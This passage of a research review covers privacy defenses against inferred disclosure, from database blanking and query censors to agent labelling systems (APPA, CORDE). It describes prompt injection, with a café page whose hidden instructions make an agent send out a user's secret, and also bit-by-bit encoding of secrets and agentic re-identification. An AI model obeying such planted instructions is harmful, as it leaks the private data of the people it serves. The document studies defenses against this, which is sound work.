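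In the gateway study, Gemini both rewrote the prompts and rated the results, so it could miss the same clue in both steps. Grötzner and Tippe also had an expert label the whole test set and a second expert review the disagreements. This helps guard against missed inferences, although experts can overlook them too.

### Readers who know more or reason better

A later model may be able to infer facts from a redacted text that an earlier model could not. Suleymanov and colleagues found that turning on step-by-step reasoning in Qwen3-8B raised the share of unprotected answers that contained sensitive content from 74% to 84%. They suggest that reasoning helps a model connect harmless facts into a sensitive conclusion. A recipient could use the same ability on a redacted text, even years after its release.

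Background knowledge matters at least as much. The gateway's imagined intruder relies on what Gemini learned in training, but a real one can also search the web. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) used a model with web search and only a few ordinary prompts to re-identify participants in Anthropic's published interviews with 125 scientists. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) responds to this threat by using a model to find phrases, or combinations of phrases, that an online search could link to the speaker. This check has the same weakness as the database censors, because it can't account for pages that don't exist yet or what a colleague of Ana's remembers.

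Human intruders often guess wrong. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) describes a test in which 30 staff spent three weeks of spare time trying to identify people from outputs of the UK's 2021 census. They made 81 claims, of which 40 were correct. That error rate is somewhat reassuring for statisticians, but an employer who acts on a wrong guess about Ana's health can still harm her.

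### Harm from an inference used in a decision

KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, argue that privacy harm can occur even when no system reveals the original record. They call a harm *compositional* if it meets three conditions:

- each step is lawful by itself;
- the harm would not have happened without every step;
- together, the steps carry information out of the setting where the person shared it, against that setting's norms, with a real effect on the person.

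In their example, a cancer survivor has a legal right not to tell insurers about the diagnosis. The survivor talks to a chatbot about the fear of relapse, and the chatbot's memory feature saves the conversation. Later, the chatbot helps fill in an insurance form. Its draft never mentions cancer but refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a health-related career break. The survivor submits the form, and the insurer's software rates them as a higher risk.

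The applicant would pay more even if nobody at the insurer concluded that they had had cancer, and even if a filter correctly found that the form didn't imply the diagnosis.

It is debatable whether this is harm without disclosure, because the form made cancer seem more likely to the insurer. A censor that measured shifts in probability would detect a leak. KC and colleagues also consider the objection that the chatbot broke EU law by using the conversation for a new purpose. They reply that the operator's stated purpose, personalised assistance, covers both uses. Their argument is legal and normative, and they offer no evidence of how often such cases occur.

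Their remedies limit how systems use information. The chatbot could record the setting in which it received information and use that information only in similar settings, and the insurer's software could ignore indirect hints about health.

A policy that lists only facts people consider private could also miss this kind of harm. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) surveyed people about hiring and predicting which students will drop out. Respondents expected discrimination or manipulation when such decisions used demographic or personality data, but they were much less likely to consider the same data private.

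## Systems built to prevent inferred disclosure, and what they cost

Redaction works on existing text. Other systems act earlier, by hiding more of the underlying data, restricting the form of answers, or controlling what the answering model reads. One design from 2026 lets information out but keeps a record that the user can inspect. Some designers measured the resulting loss of answers or time, while others only described a design.

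### Hiding entries that give a secret away

A database usually protects a sensitive entry by showing a blank in its place. Pappachan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this protection in *Preventing Inferences through Data Dependencies on Sensitive Data*, using a synthetic table of tax records for 10,000 people. They blanked some entries in the state-of-residence column and gave the table to HoloClean, a program that repairs incomplete data. HoloClean filled in every blank correctly, because strict rules link the state to other columns.

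Their own system blanks further entries until those rules no longer help a reader infer the sensitive ones. It guarantees what they call full deniability, which means the reader can't rule out any more values for a sensitive entry than if the whole table were blank. This is stricter than the guarantee of a log-and-test censor, which only stops the reader from becoming certain of a secret. For example, revealing that someone earns at most $200 an hour violates full deniability, even though the exact pay stays secret.

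Each rule describes a combination of conditions that never occurs. Suppose the clinic's table obeys two:

- No patient takes D without having H.
- No two patients have the same prescription code but different drugs.

The algorithm then takes these steps:

1. Blank the entries that the policy protects, here Ana's condition.
2. For each blank, look for a rule whose other conditions visibly hold, since a reader could infer that the remaining condition fails. Ana's record shows that she takes D, so she can't be without H.
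3. Blank an entry on which one of those other conditions depends, here Ana's drug.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the new blanks. If Ben takes D and has the same prescription code as Ana, a reader could work out her drug from his, so the algorithm also blanks one of the two codes.

When blanking any one of several entries would work, the algorithm picks the one that blocks the most inferences. It uses this quick approximation because finding the smallest possible set of blanks is NP-hard.

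#### Results on the tax records

With the extra blanks, at most 15% of HoloClean's guesses were right. An attacker who guessed according to how common each value was in the rest of the table was right 3% to 10% of the time.

In tests with 10 to 100 sensitive entries, the number of blanked entries grew in proportion to the number of sensitive ones. Choosing the extra blanks at random hid 5.3 times as many entries.

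In a further test with 1,000 sensitive entries, Pappachan and colleagues ran 1,000 queries for ranges of values in the tax-rate column and measured how many of the entries in each result were visible. For most queries, about 93% to 96% were visible, whether the system blanked only the sensitive entries or the extra ones too. Queries on pairs of columns gave similar results, with more than 95% of entries visible on average under either approach.

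The extra protection therefore has little effect on someone who analyses many records at once. The average is a poorer guide for a pharmacist who looks up Ana, because the extra blanks fall on the entries most closely linked to a secret, and Ana's drug is one of them. The number of extra blanks also depends on where the secrets are. When a tenth of the table was sensitive and the secrets were spread over several columns, the system needed few extra blanks, because many of the clues to each secret were themselves secret and already hidden.

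Weakening the guarantee only slightly reduced the number of entries the system hid. When Pappachan and colleagues let readers rule out up to half of a secret's possible values, the system hid almost as many entries as before. Letting them rule out nine-tenths reduced the number by only about 15%.

#### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee assumes that readers don't share their results and don't know which entries the policy protects. The second assumption matters because the algorithm blanks Ana's drug only if it is D. If she took another drug, the first rule would reveal nothing and the drug could stay visible. An employer who knows how the system works might therefore learn something from the blank, just as a recipient can learn from a refusal if the censor refuses only when the true answer is harmful.

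Pappachan and colleagues offer a partial defence against readers who can guess which columns are sensitive. Whenever the system blanks another entry in a record, it also blanks the sensitive column in that record, so the reader can't tell which blanks the policy required. This hid up to 1.3 times as many entries as the main algorithm and took two to three times as long. They also tested a baseline that skips the check in step 2 and hides an entry for every rule, whatever the data, which hid 1.4 times as many. They didn't propose it as a defence, but its blanks don't depend on which drug Ana takes, so it would probably reveal less to such a reader.

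The system also covers only rules without exceptions. Pappachan and colleagues left out weaker correlations because, if the system counted them all, everything in the database would depend on everything else. The system therefore does not guarantee protection against an employer who reasons that patients on D *normally* have H.

#### Censors for databases with general rules

Bonatti, Cima and colleagues assume a less ignorant recipient in *Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over ontologies* (2025). An ontology here is a database plus general rules about its contents. The recipient knows those rules, the list of possible secrets and the censor's algorithm, and lacks only the data.

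The censor keeps a history of users' questions and gives true answers for as long as it safely can, a property called "longest honeymoon". After that, it starts withholding true answers, while keeping its responses consistent with some database that contains no secrets. It uses a single history for all users, so colleagues gain nothing by sharing their answers, but one person's question can cause the censor to withhold an answer from another.

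The censor can rewrite each yes-or-no question as an ordinary database query, as *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* does for skeptical answering with acyclic policies.

Questions that ask for a list are harder. Suppose the clinic may reveal either Ana's drug or its purpose, but not both, and someone asks for everything in her record. More than one answer is then safe and as complete as possible, so the censor has to choose. Bonatti and colleagues prove that this choice is intractable in general. It becomes manageable if the operator ranks the possible answers in a fixed order and each question asks to see every value it mentions.

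The history can also grow quickly, although the censor could drop the many old questions that eventually stop affecting later answers. Bonatti and colleagues left implementation and experiments to later work, so their results show how the difficulty grows with the data, but not how long a real query would take or how many useful answers users would lose.

### Restricting the form of answers

Glukhov and colleagues proposed limiting a chatbot's replies to a list of approved templates, which are sentences with gaps, such as "[Sender] requests a meeting on [date]". A language model chooses the template that fits best, and ordinary software fills the gaps with values stored elsewhere.

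The operator can read and approve every template in advance, so the system never releases an unexpected sentence. An encoded secret is also very unlikely to match an approved sentence by chance. Glukhov and colleagues accept that users would lose many harmless answers, but they didn't measure how many.

Approving each template separately doesn't protect Ana. "[Patient] takes [drug]" and "Doctors prescribe [drug] only for [condition]" are both reasonable templates for a clinic, but together they disclose that she has H. The operator would also have to check combinations. With 1,000 fixed sentences, there are 499,500 pairs and about 8 trillion sets of five, and these counts don't include what the recipient already knows.

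#### How much a short answer can carry

A model limited to two permitted replies can still leak a long secret. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a user could get the model to use one reply for 0 and the other for 1, and so obtain a forbidden text bit by bit over many conversations, unless a filter blocks the request to use a code.

Counting the possible answers can limit such leaks without any need to understand the code. A recipient can tell two cases apart only if the two cases would produce different answers. One answer from *n* options can therefore distinguish at most *n* cases, so it carries at most log₂ *n* bits. A series of *k* answers has *n*ᵏ possible forms, so it carries at most *k* × log₂ *n* bits. Ten yes-or-no answers can take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 forms, enough to pick out one patient from 1,024.

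| Possible answers to each question | Most bits per answer | Cases that ten answers can distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (yes or no) | 1 | 1,024 |
| 3 (yes, no or a refusal) | 1.58 | 59,049 |
| 11 (a probability rounded to the nearest tenth) | 3.46 | about 26 billion |
| 10,001 (a probability to four decimal places) | 13.29 | about 10⁴⁰ |

The limit holds whatever the answers mean, as long as the operator counts everything the recipient can observe. The second row shows why a refusal counts as an answer. A variable delay before a reply would add more possibilities to count.

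This kind of limit works well for large secrets. Copying a confidential document of 2,000 characters, stored at eight bits per character, takes up to 16,000 yes-or-no answers, so a cap of 100 answers would protect most of it. But whether Ana has H is a single bit, which one answer can reveal.

#### Reducing precision

HITRUST, which publishes a security framework, similarly requires operators of AI systems to make outputs less precise and specific, for example by rounding confidence scores or using broader categories. The requirement applies, among other cases, to systems whose developers used confidential or sensitive data in training, in tuning or as reference material for prompts.

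The last two rows of the table show that rounding a probability to the nearest tenth instead of to four decimal places cuts the most information one answer can carry from about 13 bits to 3.5. Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments support the general approach, since hiding a model's numerical scores slowed attackers.

HITRUST's stated aim is to stop people from extracting information from a model or using its scores to refine an attack. Rounding does much less to prevent inference from what an answer means. If the clinic's assistant says that Ana has H with probability 0.9, her employer would learn little more from further decimal places. HITRUST explains how assessors should check compliance but gives no figures for how much the measure protects information or reduces the model's usefulness.

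A broader answer protects a secret only if it leaves out the detail that would reveal it. *Confidentiality enforcement by hybrid control of information flows* (Biskup, Tadros and Zarouali, 2017) describes a system that runs a program to answer a business partner's requests. The system keeps variables that may hold confidential data separate from those used in the reply, and data can pass between them only at marked points. At each crossing, a monitor tests what the partner could infer from the new value, earlier messages and background knowledge. The monitor replaces the value with a more general one only if the original would disclose a secret. For example, "Ana takes D" might become "Ana takes medication".

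The monitor also has to track which path the program took. Suppose a program returns Ana's next appointment if she has H and her address if she doesn't. The employer can infer whether she has H from which one it receives, even if both are harmless in themselves.

Biskup and colleagues prove that, under their design, the partner can never infer with certainty that a given secret is true. The proof covers only programs that use a restricted set of commands, and it assumes a correct description of what the partner already knows. A language model doesn't process data through marked commands like these, so the design can't track a fact through the model's reasoning.

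### Restricting what the model reads

An operator can avoid that difficulty by controlling what goes into the model. If a model's training data and inputs would be the same whether or not Ana has H, its answers would be equally likely in both cases, so no wording, code or clever question could make them reveal her condition. The condition covers training data because models sometimes memorise it.

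The employer may still use such a model to infer the secret. Even a model with no information about Ana can output the fact that doctors prescribe D only for H. If the employer has seen a packet of D on her desk, that fact is enough to conclude that she has H.

Withholding the diagnosis from the model isn't enough either, because a model that reads only Ana's medication list can still tell the employer that she takes D. Someone has to notice that the list depends on the diagnosis and restrict both. Pappachan and colleagues tried to solve this same problem with rules.

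Glukhov and colleagues outlined an access-control scheme for language models, based on security models from the 1970s. It gives every user, model, tool and file a level of trust. A tool carries out instructions only from a source at its own level or above, and a user or tool can change only files at its own level or below. These rules protect trusted data from corruption, and the researchers say different rules could protect confidentiality instead. They acknowledge that such rules alone would block too much to be practical, and suggest templates that let approved information cross between levels.

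#### Labels that follow the data

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) implements a more flexible version for AI agents. Each piece of data carries a label listing the people who may receive it and its trust level. When an agent reads several pieces, its conversation gets a label that lists only the people who may receive all of them and takes the lowest of their trust levels.

Suppose Ana's doctor, pharmacist and receptionist may all see the appointment calendar, but only the doctor and pharmacist may see her record. Once the assistant has read both the calendar and the record, it can send messages only to the doctor and pharmacist. A program outside the model enforces this before the assistant uses any tool. The program doesn't examine what a message says, so paraphrasing or encoding the diagnosis wouldn't get it to the receptionist.

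Under the same rule, the assistant can no longer send the receptionist a list of tomorrow's appointments, even though that list has nothing to do with Ana's diagnosis. Reading more data can tighten the label but never loosen it. With five possible recipients and two levels of trust, the label can tighten at most six times, after which the assistant can't send anything to anyone.

APPA checks each action twice. Before a tool runs, APPA works out what the label would be afterwards. If it checked only the current label, a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it would send the email before the label changed. After the tool runs, APPA checks the actual result before the agent can read it.

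When APPA blocks an action, it tells the agent what would make the action acceptable. The agent might first need to finish an earlier step, get permission for that one action from a person or an automated authority, or pass the data through an approved redaction tool.

Another remedy is to read sensitive data in a temporary branch of the conversation. Before the branch opens, the agent sets the form of the result, such as yes or no, a number within a range, or a choice from a list. The branch returns only that result, and the system discards the rest. A pharmacist could then learn whether a new medicine is safe with Ana's current ones without her medication list entering the main conversation.

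Kravchenko and colleagues warn that a result can pass a check of its form and still be false or harmful. Malicious instructions in the data could make the branch return a false "yes", and even a true one reveals up to one bit. Whoever configures the system has to decide who may receive that bit.

#### What the labels cost

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on 24 tasks from an existing security benchmark and 20 corporate tasks that they wrote. The benchmark tasks involved planted instructions, corrupted memory and attempts to extract data. The researchers scored the results by what the agents changed or sent. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs, and the agents completed between 64% and 91% of the tasks, depending on the model, the benchmark and the instructions.

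On the corporate tasks, protected agents completed 88% to 90% of their work. Versions without the protection completed 90% to 92.5%, but attacks succeeded in 30% to 39.5% of their runs. The cost was therefore small, though only because of the remedies. The table shows what happened to one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, when the researchers removed them:

| Version of APPA | Corporate tasks completed | Successful attacks |
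|---|---|---|
| complete | 88% | 0% |
| without temporary branches | 56.5% | 0% |
| without suggested remedies | 35% | 0% |

This is the clearest measurement here of how much useful work strict labels can block. The comparison with FIDES, an earlier label-based system from Microsoft, is weaker evidence because Kravchenko and colleagues set up the two FIDES configurations themselves and acknowledge that the configurations lacked several of the rules the tasks required. The two configurations completed only 36% to 46% of the corporate tasks and let attacks through in 26% to 35% of runs. On the established benchmark, one of them completed more tasks than APPA with one of the models.

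No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs, which would suggest a true success rate below about 0.2% if the runs were independent. But the researchers repeated the same 44 tasks, so the runs weren't independent. The tests also counted only forbidden actions and deliveries, not what a recipient could infer from permitted ones. If an employer had combined two correctly labelled messages to work out Ana's condition, that wouldn't have counted as a successful attack.

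#### Dropping labels that don't matter

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2025), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, tried to stop labels from spreading so widely by keeping only the labels of inputs that influenced the answer. If the assistant reads both Ana's record and the calendar, but the record doesn't affect the list of appointments, the list takes only the calendar's label.

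The new approach has two versions. One selects relevant documents for the prompt, and the other uses a language model that looks up similar stored examples. In tests with an AI agent, the new approach improved on a simpler method, in which the model itself predicts the right label, in more than 85% of cases. That figure compares two ways of choosing labels, so it doesn't show how often the new approach removes a label it should have kept.

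Removing labels can also create a new leak. Suppose the assistant adds a dietary warning to appointment reminders for patients with H. For a healthy patient, the medical record doesn't change the reminder, so the system removes the record's label from the reminder and lets the receptionist send it. Ana's reminder keeps the label, so the system blocks it. A receptionist who knows how the system works could infer Ana's condition from the missing reminder. Strict labels avoid this leak, but only by blocking both reminders.

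### Recording what leaves the system

All these designs have to decide in advance what may go out. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) take a different approach, which they call "confine or declare". Their system, CORDE, protects people who send private information to an AI service. Anything derived from a user's information stays inside the service by default. It can go to the provider or to an outside company only after CORDE has recorded exactly what it will send, to whom and why.

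The service runs on hardware that prevents even the machine's owner from reading a program's memory. A second protected service keeps the records. CORDE sends nothing until it receives confirmation that a record is in place, and the user can check that the records come from the same log the AI service writes to. Without this check, a dishonest provider could keep two logs and show the user the one with fewer records.

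CORDE guarantees that if a user successfully retrieves their records, every earlier disclosure of their data is among them. It does not assess whether a disclosure is harmful. Shiina and colleagues demonstrate CORDE with an agent that has access to a user's secret and looks up a café's opening hours. The café's web page contains hidden instructions to send the secret elsewhere, and the agent follows them. Its answer mentions only the opening hours, but the log shows the user exactly what the agent sent.

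Recording adds little delay. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents make frequent calls to outside services, tasks took 0.44% longer with recording than without it. That figure excludes any slowdown from the protected hardware, because both versions ran on it.

CORDE relies on the hardware working as its makers claim and on users or independent auditors checking the software. It also relies on the provider caring enough about its reputation to avoid abuses that users could discover. The provider could, for instance, record a coded message that only it can read. Shiina and colleagues assume it won't, because the message would stay in the log for others to examine later.

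In the clinic example, such a log would show Ana that the assistant had told her employer which drug she takes. An ordinary filter would have released the same answer without notifying her. The log also contains much of the information a log-and-test censor needs, so an operator could use it to test new answers before releasing them.

By itself, though, the log helps Ana only after the employer has the information, and only if she recognises what the entries imply, which people in the survey by Wang and colleagues often failed to do. The log also records only what its own service sends. If the employer learned from a leaflet what D is for, Ana would find a single harmless-looking entry about her medication.
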